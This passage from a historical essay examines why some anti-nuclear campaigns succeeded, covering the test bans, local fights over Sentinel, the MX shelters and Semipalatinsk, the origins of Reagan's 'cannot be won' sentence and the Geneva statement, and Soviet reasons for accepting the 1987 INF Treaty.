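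Campaigners had a better opportunity in August 1985, when Gorbachev stopped Soviet testing and invited the United States to do the same. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with Soviet scientists to put seismometers near the main Soviet test site. This weakened the old argument that the Soviet Union would never allow outsiders to check its compliance. Thousands of people protested at the Nevada test site, many of them inviting arrest. Reagan went on testing, arguing that a country that relied on nuclear weapons had to know they worked, and Gorbachev ended his halt after about eighteen months.

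Congress acted only after the Cold War. In 1992 it passed a law that stopped American tests for nine months, allowed at most 15 more, and banned testing after September 1996 unless another country tested. President Bush disliked the restrictions but signed the law a month before an election, because it was a spending bill that also paid for a particle accelerator in Texas, his home state. His successor, Bill Clinton, continued the halt and in 1996 signed a treaty that banned all nuclear explosions.

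The Senate rejected the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty on 13 October 1999. Only 48 senators voted in favour, 19 fewer than needed. Opponents doubted that monitors could detect very small tests, or that old warheads would stay reliable without testing. Like Kennedy, Clinton had promised the weapons laboratories a generous programme. His was meant to meet the second objection, through computer simulation and experiments that stopped short of a nuclear explosion.

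The level of public support does not explain why the Senate approved Kennedy's test ban treaty and rejected Clinton's. Polls in the late 1990s usually put support above 70 per cent, about where Harris had found it in July 1963. By Graham's rule, that should have deterred opponents. But by 1963 people had worried about fallout for years, and senators knew it, whereas in 1999 few voters would have punished a senator for voting no. The 1996 treaty was also more restrictive, since it banned underground tests as well.

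The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty that campaigners sought has never taken effect, because 44 named countries must ratify it first and the United States is among those that have not. Yet all five of the original nuclear powers had stopped testing by the time the treaty opened for signature. The end of the Cold War explains much of that, but American designers also had less to learn from another test after more than a thousand.

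### Three local victories

In 1967 the Johnson administration announced Sentinel, a system of interceptor missiles to protect American cities from a small Chinese attack. The interceptors carried nuclear warheads, and the Army planned to put some of them in suburbs. Scientists living near Chicago explained to their neighbours what this meant. In January 1969 a hostile crowd met Army officers at a public meeting in Reading, near Boston. Many of these people objected to having nuclear weapons nearby but had never objected to the weapons themselves. The new Nixon administration suspended the work in February and in March replaced Sentinel with Safeguard, which moved the interceptors away from the cities to defend missile silos.

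The MX missile met similar opposition. Carter's 1979 plan would have moved 200 missiles among 4,600 shelters in the deserts of Utah and Nevada, so that the Soviet Union couldn't tell which shelters to hit. Ranchers, environmentalists and the Western Shoshone people objected to the loss of land and scarce water. In May 1981 the leaders of the Mormon Church, to which most people in Utah belonged, also opposed the plan. So did Senator Paul Laxalt of Nevada, a conservative and one of Reagan's closest friends. Reagan abandoned the shelters that October, partly because they were enormously expensive and Weinberger thought the Soviet Union could build enough warheads to hit them all. The missiles eventually went into existing silos in Wyoming, where opposition was weaker.

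The Soviet Union had carried out more than 450 nuclear tests near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. In February 1989 an underground test there leaked radioactive gas. The poet Olzhas Suleimenov, who was due to read his work on television, talked about the leak instead and called a public meeting. Thousands came, and they named their movement Nevada–Semipalatinsk in solidarity with the protesters at the American site. It gathered more than a million signatures, and coal miners threatened to strike. Soviet officials cancelled 11 of the 18 tests planned for that year and held the site's last test in October. In August 1991, days after a failed coup in Moscow, Kazakhstan's president, Nursultan Nazarbayev, closed the site permanently.

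A few years earlier the Soviet police would have broken up such a movement. It depended on the freer speech and elections that Gorbachev had introduced, and then on the collapse of Moscow's authority over Kazakhstan.

### What separated them

| Campaign | Allies with power over the decision | What the government kept |
|---|---|---|
| CND | None while in office | The whole British arsenal |
| Freeze | A House majority, but not the Senate or the president | Its new weapons, though fewer MX missiles |
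| Complete test ban | President Clinton, but too few senators | Its warheads and laboratories |
| Sentinel | Members of Congress from the affected suburbs | Interceptors, at other sites |
| MX shelters | Conservative senators and the Mormon Church | The missile, in Wyoming |
| Nevada–Semipalatinsk | Kazakhstan's own leaders | A second test site, in the Arctic |

Cost does not explain why some campaigns succeeded and others failed. It counted against the MX shelters, but Forsberg's Call also promised large savings, and the British government would have saved a great deal without Trident.

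Famous allies were not enough either. George Kennan, who devised the American policy of containing the Soviet Union, endorsed the Call, as did a former director of the CIA and a former defence secretary. But all three had left office, while Laxalt was a sitting senator from Reagan's party who could telephone the president. Local campaigns found allies like Laxalt more easily because the harm fell on particular places, and the politicians who represented those places had to oppose the harm whatever they thought about nuclear strategy.

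Only Kazakhstan had anything like a formal veto, and only at the end. In the American cases, the government did not want to fight its own supporters over a site when it could choose another. Where local people had no such leverage, a local campaign could fail as badly as a national one. The women who camped outside the Greenham Common air base in England from September 1981 wanted to keep out 96 cruise missiles. In December 1982, some 30,000 women joined hands around its nine-mile fence. Margaret Thatcher's government accepted the missiles anyway, because it had promised its allies it would and did not depend on the protesters' votes. The local council spent years trying to evict the camp.

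All three local victories left the government's strategy largely intact, as the test ban had in 1963. This is the most consistent difference in the table, but it may exaggerate how well modest demands do, because many local campaigns that lost have left little trace in the historical record. Large campaigns also made larger demands, so their poorer record does not show that size doesn't help. That record does count against Wittner's conclusion, since the biggest movements should have had the most influence on central questions of strategy, where they won least.

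Some of the smaller victories contributed to later treaties and laws. Safeguard survived in the Senate in August 1969 only on a tied vote, which gave Nixon a good reason to limit missile defences by treaty while he still had some to trade. The loss of the Utah and Nevada shelters left the MX without a secure base, which helped make the administration keener on START. The Soviet Union tested once more, in the Arctic in October 1990, and its halt made it easier for Congress to stop American testing in 1992. Mark Hatfield, a sponsor of the 1992 law, had proposed a freeze in 1979, which gave Kehler the idea for the Massachusetts ballot.

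## The 1985 statement that nuclear war cannot be won

While the White House was campaigning against the Freeze, Reagan began telling audiences that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". In November 1985 he and Gorbachev used the same words in their joint statement at Geneva, and governments still repeat them. The sentence limited no weapons, but it raises the questions of whether protest changed what Reagan said and whether his words then affected what he did.

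### The radio address of April 1982

Speaking from Camp David on 17 April 1982, Reagan welcomed the concern of people who pointed to the horror of nuclear war (Reagan Library, 1982). He said that everyone who had governed America in the nuclear age had had to recognise that such a war "cannot be won and must never be fought". To those who protested against it, he could only say, "I'm with you."

He then rejected their main demand. He said that a freeze would be fine if the two sides were equal, but that the Soviet Union had pulled ahead in the 1970s and he would not accept an agreement that "perpetuates current disparities". He agreed with the protesters about the danger but used the rest of the speech to argue for more weapons, with reductions to follow.

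Some accounts give a later date for the sentence. The Stimson Center's *The Canonical Affirmation* (2019) dates its first use to Reagan's speech to the Japanese parliament on 11 November 1983. The Foreign Service Journal (2022) mentions only his State of the Union address of January 1984. The mistake matters because it makes later events look like possible causes. By November 1983 relations between the superpowers were very bad, and Reagan had watched an advance copy of *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas City. Either could have prompted the sentence if he had first said it that month, but he had already said it nineteen months earlier.

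| Date | Who and where | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| 17 April 1982 | Reagan, radio address | "cannot be won and must never be fought" |
| 11 November 1983 | Reagan, Japanese Diet | "can never be won and must never be fought" |
| 25 January 1984 | Reagan, State of the Union | As in 1982, but addressed to the Soviet people |
| 21 November 1985 | Reagan and Gorbachev, Geneva | As in 1982, now something both sides "have agreed" |
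| 1987 and 1988 | Reagan and Gorbachev, Washington and Moscow | Repeated |
| June 2021 | Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin, Geneva | Repeated |
| January 2022 | China, France, Russia, the UK and the US | Repeated |

### Talk of surviving a nuclear war

Reagan had good reason to reassure people in the spring of 1982, because members of his administration had frightened them. George Bush, his vice-president, had told the *Los Angeles Times* in 1980 that a nuclear war could have a winner. In October 1981 Reagan himself told a group of editors that he could imagine armies using nuclear weapons on the battlefield without either superpower attacking the other's homeland. Thomas K. Jones, a Pentagon official, thought the United States could recover from a nuclear war in two to four years. He said that "if there are enough shovels to go around, everybody's going to make it," and advised Americans to dig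 holes and cover them with doors and three feet of earth.

The journalist Richard Halloran recounts Jones's interview in *Protracted Nuclear War* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2008) and writes that such talk set off a political backlash that soon made Reagan backtrack. At a press conference in March 1982, Reagan said he did not believe a nuclear war could have any winners and that "everybody would be a loser". The radio address followed about two weeks later, a month after Senators Kennedy and Hatfield introduced their freeze resolution and a day before Ground Zero Week, a series of public meetings about nuclear war in hundreds of American towns.

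Wittner's *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament* presents the sentence as part of a dramatic change in the administration's language. He discusses it alongside the speaking campaign that officials ran from the spring of 1982 until late the next spring. One official remembered that a speaker sent to Chicago had to reach a college, a civic group and two radio or television programmes. The dates support Wittner, as does the speech, in which Reagan addressed the protesters directly. But this is evidence about why Reagan spoke then, and he could have adopted his critics' language without believing it.

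### What Reagan already believed

Several historians think Reagan did believe it. In *Reagan's Secret War*, Martin and Annelise Anderson, who both worked in his administration, trace his dread of nuclear weapons to 1945. That December, he gave a dramatic reading of a poem against the bomb at a Hollywood dinner. He would have repeated it two days later if his film studio had not objected. The Andersons find no record of him discussing the morality of the weapons for the next 22 years. In 1967, as governor of California, he told students that his generation had brought "a permanent terror to the world", and in 1976 he warned the Republican convention about missiles that could destroy civilisation in minutes.

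The earliest public remark by Reagan about abolishing nuclear weapons that the Andersons can find came on 23 March 1982, at the end of an interview with the editors of the *New York Post*. Asked about Soviet rearmament, he said the aim must be to reduce nuclear weapons, paused, and added "if not totally eliminating" them. The Andersons count more than 150 later references to the idea. Paul Lettow's *Ronald Reagan and His Quest to Abolish Nuclear Weapons* (2005) and Beth Fischer's chapter for Gassert and colleagues make a similar case.

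The best evidence for Reagan's sincerity is what he said when he had no public to win over. On 21 April 1982, four days after the broadcast, the National Security Council met to plan the American position for START. Reagan ended by saying he regretted that the United States could not propose zero, as it had for missiles in Europe, or do what Eisenhower had once proposed for all nuclear weapons. Nobody at the table responded.

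The Andersons' case fits the dates less neatly than they suggest. Reagan's fear of nuclear weapons was decades older than the Freeze, so the Freeze cannot have caused it. But his first public wish to be rid of them came less than two weeks after the freeze resolution reached the Senate. The Andersons stress what he had learned about the Soviet arsenal, including at a briefing on 18 February that he called "a sobering experience" in his diary. Yet he concluded from the briefing that nobody could argue against American rearmament.

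Most of Reagan's predecessors also thought nuclear war could not be won, but they did not want to abolish nuclear weapons. Reagan's convictions explain why he kept repeating the sentence after the Freeze had faded. But he had held those convictions since 1945, and it was the protests that explain why he chose that April to say so on the radio.

### The scare of 1983 and the election of 1984

On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board. In early November NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which headquarters staff practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Some Soviet leaders feared it might be cover for a real attack. According to the Stimson Center, Moscow ordered its intelligence officers to step up their watch for signs of preparation, such as lights on late at the Pentagon and unusual activity at blood banks.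 Historians still argue about how close the Soviet Union came to acting on these fears.

Reagan spoke to the Diet while the exercise was still under way, before word of the Soviet alarm could have reached him. The scare may have affected the next version of his statement. On 18 November he wrote in his diary that the Soviets were so afraid of attack that someone ought to tell them nobody in Washington intended one. In January 1984, as Arms Control Wonk (2019) recounts, he told the Soviet people directly that there was "only one sane policy, for your country and mine". He added that the only value in the two nations having nuclear weapons was to make sure that nobody ever used them.

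Beth Fischer argued in an earlier book, *The Reagan Reversal* (1997), that the events of that autumn turned Reagan's Soviet policy towards conciliation. The change was probably less sudden. According to the Hoover Institution's *Introductory Essay*, he had already exchanged letters that summer with the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, about their shared wish to eliminate the nuclear threat.

The January 1984 address also came at the start of an election year, and four days later Reagan announced that he was running again. His opponents called him a warmonger, so he had good reason to talk about peace. The election may explain why the sentence had such a prominent place in that speech, but he had first used it two and a half years before polling day, and by the time of Geneva he could not stand again. The election may have mattered more in Moscow. *The Strategic Concept*, a chapter on the negotiator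 Paul Nitze, records that Konstantin Chernenko, Andropov's successor, wrote to propose new arms talks only after Reagan had won.

### Who put the sentence into the Geneva statement

The Geneva summit of 19–21 November 1985 was the first meeting between American and Soviet leaders in six years. Reagan and Gorbachev spent almost five of the summit's fifteen official hours alone with their interpreters. They quarrelled fiercely over SDI, which Gorbachev wanted Reagan to abandon. They also agreed to visit each other's countries, and accepted in principle the idea of halving their strategic arsenals.

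The two governments had arrived without a draft statement. Moscow had wanted one for weeks, but Reagan had held back, and his officials were divided. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Seeks Declaration to End Arms Impasse* reported in September that the State Department wanted something substantive. The Pentagon did not even want to repeat two phrases from a January communiqué, one of them about "preventing an arms race in space", because it feared this would lead to limits on SDI. The Pentagon's caution came from its head, Weinberger, who tried to sabotage the meeting itself, according to a first-person recollection in The Foreign Service Journal (2016), apparently by Shultz.

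Shultz gives the fullest account of the drafting in his memoir, *Turmoil and Triumph*. After the first night, Rozanne Ridgway, the assistant secretary of state who led the American drafters, reported that the Soviets could not accept a single American formulation. On the second evening Reagan let Shultz negotiate properly, and the officials who had attacked the idea of a statement back in Washington asked to join the drafting team, which included Richard Perle of the Pentagon. The work stopped when the Soviets made a cultural agreement depend on American concessions over airline routes. Shultz blamed the deputy foreign minister, Georgi Kornienko, and confronted him at the Reagans' dinner. An interpreter heard Gorbachev tell Kornienko, "We don't go back on our agreements." Talks resumed at midnight and finished at about six in the morning.

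The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* names Ridgway and the Soviet diplomat Aleksandr Bessmertnykh as the negotiators that night, and reports that the office's researchers found no formal memorandum of their conversation. The surviving accounts treat this sentence differently. Shultz notes only that it came "right out of an earlier Reagan speech". The National Security Archive's *To the Geneva Summit* (2005) lists it among the things Gorbachev obtained, after he had failed to get a recommitment to SALT II or the strict reading of the ABM Treaty that would have blocked SDI.

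These accounts are compatible. A Soviet drafter who wanted a pledge against nuclear war may have seen Reagan's own words as the best way to get one, though this is a guess. Soviet leaders certainly wanted such a pledge. Leonid Brezhnev had said in October 1981 that only someone bent on suicide would start a nuclear war in the hope of winning it, and in his first letter to Reagan, in March 1985, Gorbachev wrote of their common interest in preventing one.

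There is no sign that anyone resisted the sentence. Kornienko's obstruction concerned airlines. The Pentagon's known objections concerned space weapons, and it lost on that point, since the statement repeated the aim of preventing an arms race in space. Two neighbouring phrases look more like the result of bargaining. One stressed the importance of preventing any war between the two countries, "whether nuclear or conventional", which suited NATO's strategy of flexible response. In the other, both sides promised not to seek military superiority, which the 1980 Republican platform had promised to restore. Gorbachev had complained during the talks about Americans who traced everything the Soviet Union did to a plan for supremacy, according to the State Department's *Reagan-Gorbachev Meeting* (1985).

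European allies had some influence on the Geneva summit. Both leaders trusted Margaret Thatcher and took her advice, but there is no evidence that she or any other ally asked for the sentence on nuclear war. New marches did not force it either, because the largest had taken place two years earlier. Protest affected the summit mainly through what Reagan had already said in 1982, which he could not easily refuse to sign.

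### The war plans of 1981–1987

The classified documents show the American government preparing throughout to fight a long nuclear war, although Reagan's speeches alone would suggest that its policy had reversed in 1982.

| Date | What Reagan said | What his administration did |
|---|---|---|
| March 1982 | A nuclear war would have no winners | Weinberger signed guidance on fighting a prolonged nuclear war |
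| April–May 1982 | A nuclear war "cannot be won" | Reagan signed a directive to develop "a capability to sustain protracted nuclear conflict" |
| November 1983 | The same, to the Diet | The first Pershing II and cruise missiles reached Europe |
| 1985 | The same, with Gorbachev | Reagan's January instructions for arms talks defended the build-up begun in 1981 |
| 1986 | Repeated the sentence in meetings with Gorbachev | The B-1B bomber and the MX missile entered service |
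| 1987 | The same, in Washington | The Trident II submarine missile began flight tests |

Reagan signed the directive on 20 May 1982, 33 days after the radio address. Ten days later Halloran, then at the *New York Times*, published the substance of Weinberger's guidance. The guidance called for American forces that could "prevail" and make the Soviet Union seek an early end to the war on terms favourable to the United States.

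Weinberger denied any contradiction. He too said that a nuclear war could have no winners, but he argued that Soviet leaders would be deterred only if they knew American forces could survive and keep retaliating for a long time. He added that any defence secretary who did not plan to prevail deserved impeachment. The historian Theodore Draper replied in the *New York Review of Books* that Weinberger himself had distinguished the forces needed to win a nuclear war from those needed to deter one. General David Jones, the retiring chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that a nuclear war could stay limited and called preparing for a long one potentially "a bottomless pit".

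Weinberger's position is coherent, and earlier administrations had planned in much the same way. It also shows how little the statement ruled out, since a government could believe that nobody would win a nuclear war and still buy every weapon it would want for fighting one. Reagan's guidance on nuclear war planning stayed in force until 1997, when President Clinton replaced it with a directive that reportedly dropped the aim of prevailing. *Negotiating Primacy* finds that in arms control, too, the administration adopted the language of stability while seeking an advantage.

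The sentence changed how officials talked. Halloran recalls that the Pentagon stopped speaking of "winnable" nuclear war and the public argument died down. That was a success for the protesters, but it may also have weakened their movement, since people had less reason to march once they no longer heard officials discuss surviving a nuclear war.

The statement probably mattered more in the Soviet Union. Gorbachev had failed to stop SDI, and at home he played down that disagreement and stressed the joint condemnation of nuclear war. The Supreme Soviet, the country's legislature, passed a resolution calling this understanding "extremely important". In the translation held by DTIC, the Pentagon's technical archive, nuclear war "must never be unleashed" and can have no winners. The Russian version thus put more weight on not starting a war. With Reagan's signature beside his own, Gorbachev could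 tell doubters at home that the Americans did not intend to attack, which made it easier to propose cuts.

American officials were pleased about other things. The day after the summit, one told the *Los Angeles Times* that it was "a little bit astonishing" to have a statement in which Moscow accepted the American agenda on offensive weapons without recording its objections to SDI (*Reagan Scores Clear Victory as Soviets OK Acceleration of Arms Talks*). Shultz later gave the sentence more weight and remembered both leaders citing it repeatedly. In the *Foreign Service Journal* recollection, it marks the start of reducing the number of nuclear weapons. The number did start to fall two years later with the INF Treaty, but that required decisions about particular missiles that the sentence did not settle.

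### From the Cold War to 2026

Reagan and Gorbachev repeated the sentence in their *Bilateral Post-Summit Statement* of December 1987, published in the Los Angeles Times. In Moscow the following year they called it their "solemn conviction", according to Alpha History. It then dropped out of summit statements for long periods. Presidents Biden and Putin revived it in Geneva in June 2021, according to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation.

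On 3 January 2022 the leaders of the five states that the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) affirmed the 1985 statement together for the first time. They added that nuclear weapons, while they existed, "should serve defensive purposes, deter aggression, and prevent war", so each state could sign without changing its forces. Seven weeks later Russia invaded Ukraine, and within days Putin put his nuclear forces on a higher level of alert to warn other countries not to intervene.

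A commentary in 19FortyFive accuses Putin of spending a decade dismantling the principle. It also wrongly places Reagan's 1984 remark about the only value of nuclear weapons in the Geneva statement. *When Gorbachev and Reagan Tried to End the Nuclear Threat* (von Hippel, 2026) presents Geneva's aftermath as encouragement in a "crumbling world order". New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, had expired in February 2026. None of the five governments appears to have formally withdrawn the 2022 statement, but Russia has threatened Ukraine's allies without doing so.

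## Why the Soviet Union accepted zero in 1987

For more than five years, Soviet leaders rejected Reagan's 1981 offer to keep new American missiles out of Europe if the Soviet Union scrapped its SS-20s. In 1987 they agreed, and also gave up a class of shorter-range missiles that the offer had not covered. By then the American missiles had arrived and the biggest marches were four years past, so neither the missiles nor the marches explain the timing unless something had also changed in Moscow.

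### The abolition plan of January 1986

On 15 January 1986, two months after the Geneva summit, Gorbachev proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by the end of the century. The superpowers would begin by halving their long-range weapons and removing their medium-range missiles from Europe. Britain, France and China would join in 1990. The plan would also ban nuclear testing and weapons in space.

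The Soviet General Staff drafted the plan, though it resembled a peace movement's programme. Svetlana Savranskaya and Thomas Blanton, in their chapter for Gassert and colleagues, write that the chief of the General Staff, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, had officers working on it in secret by the spring of 1985. He held it back until the Geneva summit gave him reason to think Reagan might listen. Another Soviet general recalled Akhromeyev's reasoning that if the Americans did accept, the Soviet Union could make full use of its larger conventional forces. In both capitals, then, some of the officials behind a proposal for zero expected the other side to refuse it, while their leader hoped it would succeed.

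Anatoly Chernyaev, who became Gorbachev's foreign policy adviser that year, wrote in his diary that Gorbachev seemed to have decided to end the arms race "at all costs". He later thought the plan was mainly military propaganda. Gorbachev's spokesman Andrei Grachev thought Gorbachev had used it to trap his generals, who could hardly oppose deep cuts they had proposed themselves.

Reagan wrote in his diary that "we'd be hard put to explain how we could turn it down". Most of his officials and allies wanted to turn it down, and his reply in February took up only the medium-range missiles.

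### Reykjavik

That summer Gorbachev, frustrated by slow talks in Geneva, suggested another meeting with Reagan. According to Holloway's *The Soviet Preparation for Reykjavik*, Akhromeyev and two senior diplomats drafted a negotiating position, but Chernyaev told Gorbachev it was not daring enough. Chernyaev advised offering to remove all medium-range missiles from Europe without counting British and French weapons, which Soviet negotiators had long insisted on including. Gorbachev took most of this advice. He told the Politburo that without concessions the country would be drawn into an arms race "beyond our strength".

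At Reykjavik on 11 and 12 October 1986, Reagan and Gorbachev came close to agreeing that neither side would keep medium-range missiles in Europe and each could keep 100 warheads elsewhere. But Gorbachev would sign nothing unless Reagan confined research on SDI, his missile defence programme, to the laboratory. Reagan refused, and the summit ended without an agreement. Reagan complained in the U.S. State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 260* that the Soviets had tied every subject into a single package aimed at "killing" SDI.

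Most of the treaty's central bargain existed by October 1986, so any explanation of why the treaty came in 1987 has to account for Gorbachev's decision to drop the link to SDI in February 1987.

### Untying the package

That winter, several people urged Gorbachev to drop the link. Andrei Sakharov, whom he had just released from internal exile, told an international forum in Moscow that the superpowers should make progress on arms control even if it meant settling the medium-range missiles separately. Sakharov had already said this privately to two American scientists. They were probably Frank von Hippel and Jeremy Stone, since the Bukovsky Archive lists a KGB note to Gorbachev, dated 1 January 1987, that accompanied a transcript of Sakharov's conversation with them.

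In early February a group from the Council on Foreign Relations, including former secretaries of state Henry Kissinger and Cyrus Vance, visited Moscow. They told Akhromeyev that talks could not advance while every issue depended on all the others. He insisted on keeping the issues in a single package.

Alexander Yakovlev, one of Gorbachev's closest allies, settled the matter in a memorandum of 25 February (National Security Archive 2019). He argued that the Iran–Contra scandal, over secret arms sales to Iran, had weakened Reagan, that the American right was gaining influence, and that only a major Soviet initiative could produce a treaty before Reagan left office. The Soviet Union was also about to resume nuclear testing, and Yakovlev wanted a dramatic announcement to limit the damage to its image in Europe. He said little about Soviet security or SDI.

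A Soviet background paper for Reykjavik, which Holloway published, describes the disadvantages of the halt to nuclear testing that Gorbachev began in 1985 and the United States did not join. Its writers said the Americans had carried out at least 15 tests for new weapons that would turn a nuclear explosion into a beam or a stream of fragments, while the Soviet Union had postponed three tests of its own. They wanted to resume testing, and suggested offering a lower limit on the size of explosions to soften "the negative reaction of world public opinion".

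The Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing on 26 February, and the Politburo agreed the same day to negotiate on the missiles separately from SDI. Eduard Shevardnadze, the foreign minister, said that the timing would help restore trust in Europe after the test. Wittner, in Boston Review, quotes notes in which Gorbachev calls the decision "our response to the state of public opinion around the world". Gorbachev announced the decision on 28 February. According to a CIA chronology, the United States had a draft treaty ready four days later.

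Wittner attributes the decision to the advice of antinuclear activists. Some activists did advise separate talks on the missiles, but so did Kissinger, and American negotiators had wanted them all along. Yakovlev's main argument was about the American political calendar. Still, the evidence that public opinion affected the timing is unusually good, because Yakovlev, Shevardnadze and Gorbachev all mentioned it in private when the decision was made. The antinuclear public did not stop the Soviet Union from resuming nuclear tests, but fear of its reaction helped bring the missile concession forward.

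### The shorter-range missiles

The next obstacle was missiles with ranges of 500 to 1,000 km, which the Soviet Union had in large numbers and the United States no longer deployed. US Secretary of State George Shultz went to Moscow in April and insisted on the right to match them. Gorbachev offered to destroy them all. Shultz also wanted the treaty to cover the SS-23 (Oka), a mobile missile that the Soviet army had only recently received. Soviet officials gave its range as 400 km, which would have put it outside the treaty. Shultz warned that if it stayed, the United States would have to deploy a similar missile in Europe, and Gorbachev gave way.

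Gorbachev and Shevardnadze kept Akhromeyev out of the room until they had made the concession. Shevardnadze wrote in his memoirs that Akhromeyev had sat beside Gorbachev during the talks on these missiles. The transcripts show that he had not, which is a reason to be cautious about Soviet memoirs. The defence minister, Sergei Sokolov, called the decision a "state crime". At the end of May, a young West German, Mathias Rust, flew a light aircraft through Soviet air defences and landed beside Red Square. Gorbachev used the embarrassment to replace Sokolov with the more compliant Dmitri Yazov.

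Giving up the SS-23 was a smaller concession than Sokolov made it sound. A Soviet paper of October 1987 gives the missile's actual range as up to 600 km and recommends not telling the Americans. Had the Soviets reported that range, the treaty would have covered the missile anyway.

### What the treaty required

NATO accepted this second zero in June. In July, Gorbachev agreed to give up the missiles in Asia as well, and in August Kohl removed the last German obstacle by promising to scrap West Germany's Pershing IA missiles. In October, Gorbachev declined to set a date for a summit because Shultz would not agree on outlines for a treaty on long-range weapons. He relented within days, and he and Reagan signed the INF Treaty in Washington on 8 December.

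| Range | Soviet missiles destroyed | American missiles destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000–5,500 km | 654 SS-20, 149 SS-4, 6 SS-5, 80 cruise missiles (889 in all) | 234 Pershing II, 443 cruise missiles (677 in all) |
| 500–1,000 km | 718 SS-12, 239 SS-23 (957 in all) | 169 Pershing IA |
| Total | 1,846 | 846 |

The Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States, and the gap in warheads was even wider because each SS-20 could carry three warheads. Both sides finished destroying their missiles by the end of May 1991.

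Each side had to tell the other how many missiles it had and where they were. Inspectors then checked the figures, watched the destruction, and could visit at short notice for 13 years. Each side also kept resident inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah. A quarter-century earlier, Khrushchev had refused more than two or three inspections a year because he thought inspectors would be spies. Now the Soviets accepted inspections "any time and place" and offered a stricter system than the Americans would allow on their own territory.

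### Fear of the Pershing II

In his memoirs, Gorbachev explained the decision by saying that the treaty "removed a pistol held to our head". He had used almost the same image in private on 4 October 1986, while preparing for Reykjavik, so he did not invent it afterwards to justify the treaty.

NATO experts estimated that a Pershing II would take 15 to 20 minutes to reach Soviet territory, while Soviet officials said 5 to 8. West German diplomats found that the Soviet figure left out the roughly ten minutes Soviet equipment would need to confirm a launch. American specialists thought the missile lacked the range and accuracy to destroy the Soviet leadership in a surprise attack, but Soviet leaders did not believe them.

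This fear explains why the Soviet military supported a treaty that required it to destroy far more missiles than the Americans. It explains the timing less well, because the first Pershing IIs had arrived in 1983. An explanation based on this fear must also account for Moscow's rejection of the 1982 "walk in the woods" compromise, which would have cancelled the Pershing II. Soviet leaders may still have hoped then that West European protesters would keep the missiles out without Soviet concessions, so the fear could have become urgent only when that hope failed.

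It is also unclear how much danger Gorbachev saw. Chernyaev wrote in his diary for January 1986 that Gorbachev had recognised that "no one will attack us even if we disarm totally". If he believed that, he had little reason to fear the pistol he described. Perhaps he thought war unlikely but did not want to depend on a few minutes' warning. He may also have chosen the image for colleagues who worried more than he did.

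The other military reason was that the SS-20s had little use, so the Soviet Union lost less by giving them up than the number of missiles suggests. By the mid-1970s Soviet planners had concluded that a nuclear war in Europe would ruin their own offensive. Their plans required troops to advance 150 km a day, but their studies found that troops on a nuclear battlefield could not manage even 50 km and that most would die of radiation. According to Vitaly Kataev, a Central Committee official, a few party secretaries and the defence minister had decided to deploy the SS-20 under pressure from the missile designers and factories, without asking experts.

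### The cost of the arms race

Gorbachev's remark about a race "beyond our strength" is good evidence that Soviet economic weakness influenced him, because he made it to the Politburo when he needed its approval for his terms. Chernyaev also wrote that the country had to be free of the arms race to recover. But medium-range missiles were a small part of the two sides' arsenals, and destroying the nearly new SS-23s cost money, so the savings would have to come from later agreements. Gorbachev treated the INF Treaty as a first step and wanted a treaty halving long-range weapons before Reagan left office, but the two sides did not sign a treaty cutting those weapons until 1991.

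Economic strain also does not easily explain the decision of February 1987. The expensive new arms race that Gorbachev feared at Reykjavik was largely the one SDI threatened to start, and his package was meant to prevent it. If cost had been his only concern, he should have kept the missile deal tied to limits on SDI. He could drop that condition because he had come to think that SDI would not work, or at least that the Soviet Union need not copy it. The economic explanation therefore depends partly on how he reached that view.

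Anatoly Dobrynin, Soviet ambassador in Washington for 24 years, wrote that Reagan's belligerence had "backfired" because it led Soviet leaders to prepare for a long confrontation instead of making new proposals. Chernyaev and Gorbachev also denied that American strength had intimidated them. These accounts fit the years up to 1985, when Moscow offered little. They are harder to reconcile with Gorbachev's comparison of the Pershing II to a pistol, since the missile was part of that strength. The denials are more believable about Reagan's build-up as a whole than about this missile.

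### Scientists, physicians and social democrats

Risse-Kappen (1994) argues in *Ideas do not float freely* that neither the balance of power nor the economy can explain the specific content of the change in Soviet policy. He traces some of it to ideas that Soviet reformers had picked up from Western scholars, scientists and politicians. The most important was "common security", the belief that neither side can be safe while the other feels threatened. Egon Bahr and other West German Social Democrats developed it, and an international commission under the Swedish politician Olof Palme made it widely known in 1982. Soviet experts met its Western supporters at the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both blocs had discussed nuclear weapons since 1957.

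In a related argument, Matthew Evangelista's book *Unarmed Forces* (1999) credits Pugwash, American scientists and the physicians' movement with influencing Soviet policy on nuclear testing, missile defence and conventional forces. The American cardiologist Bernard Lown founded the physicians' movement with his Soviet colleague Yevgeny Chazov, who treated Kremlin leaders. In Evangelista's account, the centralised Soviet state was hard for outsiders to reach, but someone who won over the leader could change policy quickly. Risse-Kappen also thinks institutions determined how much influence the same ideas had in Moscow, Bonn and Washington.

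Common security explains the inspections and the unequal cuts better than the other explanations do. Soviet negotiators had traditionally demanded numerical equality, especially in reductions. A leader who believed that frightening his neighbours made his own country less safe had a reason to destroy more missiles than they did and to let them check. But Gorbachev didn't need to learn this from campaigners. In March 1987, Margaret Thatcher told him that Soviet forces, and the memory of the invasions of Hungary and Czechoslovakia, frightened Europeans, and he repeated her point in Politburo discussions.

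The scientists' clearest contribution concerned SDI. Yevgeny Velikhov and Roald Sagdeev, Soviet physicists who knew the American critics of the programme, told Gorbachev that it was not feasible. By early 1987, his fear that it could be used for a first strike had faded, which made it easier to negotiate without restricting SDI. Other evidence counts against a large role for Western scientists. The proposal to remove the missiles came from the General Staff, and Yakovlev's memorandum did not rely on the case against SDI. Kataev later regretted that Soviet specialists had paid too little attention to American scientists' criticisms. The contacts therefore seem to have influenced Gorbachev and his circle more than the officials who prepared the negotiations.

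### Winning over Western opinion

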